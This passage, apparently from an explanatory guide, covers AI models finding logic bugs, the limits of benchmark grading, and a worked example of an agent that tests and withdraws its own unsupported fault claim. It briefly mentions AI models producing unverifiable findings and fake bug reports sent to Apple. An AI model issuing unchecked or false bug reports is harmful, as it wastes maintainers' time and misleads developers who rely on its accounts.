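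Anthropic's researchers point out that finding a logic bug requires inferring what the code is meant to do, which language models are good at. Fuzzing and symbolic execution are good at producing inputs, but they still need a check that recognises a wrong result. Fuzzing found only one bug even when the model had the rule the code should follow, so a missing rule can't be the whole explanation. The model probably also had trouble turning the rule into a working check, or the fuzzer rarely reached the inputs that mattered.

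These scores measure how many bugs a method finds, and false findings don't lower them. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and failed inputs didn't count against it if one worked. The researchers also assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the bug, though one of 1,000 inputs could succeed for some other reason. A developer who receives the model's claims one at a time, with no fixed version to compare them against, is much less able to check them than this grader was.

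A finding that matches no known bug can still be real. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the models found 316 other bugs in the old versions. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. A benchmark that counted every finding outside its answer key as false would have been wrong at least 189 times.

The proof method also worked on current software. It revealed more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. One error, in the code since 2020, let a local user gain extra privileges because the checker applied a rule about pointers to a comparison of only 32 bits. The kernel's developers received reports of all the errors and have been releasing fixes for several months. A fix from the code's maintainers is good independent evidence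 that the finding was real.

Newer models find more of the 21 bugs. Without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 5.5 found 13 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Antipov notes that the newer models can recall some of the old bugs, which may explain part of the gain. Giving Mythos 5 the rule raised its score from 11 to 20, which suggests that a team can get much better reviews just by writing down what its code must never do.

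### The checkout report, concluded

The agent in the checkout example found 40 resets in ten minutes and 12 orders with no shipping time, and claimed that a connection leak was losing orders. Before running the queries, it now writes down what would disprove each part of the claim.

| Part of the claim | Result that would disprove it | What the agent finds |
|---|---|---|
| The resets are abnormal | The same rate in a healthy week | 280 resets in the same ten minutes of seven ordinary days, an average of 40 a day |
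| The resets made checkouts fail | A successful retry for every reset | All 40 retries succeeded |
| The 12 orders are stuck | No order older than the usual wait for dispatch | All 12 are under a day old, and the shop usually takes two days |
| Connections are leaking | A level count over an hour of normal traffic | Between 21 and 24 open connections in six readings |

For the first row, the agent confirms that the number of checkouts stayed about the same on those seven days and that no customer complained. For the second row, it matches each reset to its retry by request number instead of relying on the totals, and extends the search window by a minute in each direction.

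Every result contradicts the claim, so the agent withdraws its report. It writes instead that the service logged 40 resets, the usual number, and that every retry succeeded. It adds that the 12 orders are waiting for dispatch, and that it found no fault but didn't examine the warehouse system. The developer can read this in a few seconds and has no reason to change the connection code.

The agent hasn't proved that the service is healthy. A leak that adds one connection a day would hardly show in an hour and could also have been present in the comparison week. But nothing the agent has seen suggests such a leak.

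### Real faults that strict checks reject

A rule that agents may report only what they can reproduce will also suppress some real faults. If a fault affects a share *r* of requests, then:

chance of missing it in *n* attempts = (1 − r)^n

If one checkout in 1,000 fails, 100 trial checkouts will all succeed about 90% of the time. The agent would need roughly 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. It may never see one if the fault depends on something the trials lack, such as heavy traffic or an unusual customer name.

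From 2010 until version 3.51.3, SQLite had a bug that its developers never managed to reproduce in ordinary use. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, quotes their explanation that the bug depended on two operations coinciding within a very short time. To check their fix, the developers added code to SQLite that forces the operations to coincide. An agent that spotted this bug by reading the code would have dropped a correct finding if it had to reproduce the bug by running the database normally.

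Strict rules for submitting reports can have a similar effect. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) describes a complaint by Bynario, a group of security researchers, that Apple's new bug reward policy had delayed their attempts to report dozens of vulnerabilities. One was a working attack on macOS, valued at $200,000 in the headline.

A team can limit the loss by treating "not reproduced" as a separate result from "disproved", much as EVIDENT keeps the warnings it can't resolve. An agent should have to reproduce a fault before it changes a running system or sends a report to volunteers like curl's maintainers. Within its own team, it can still record a suspected fault that it couldn't reproduce, along with the evidence, the number of attempts and the conditions it tried. If the fault could do serious damage, someone can then build a test that forces those conditions,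 as SQLite's developers did.
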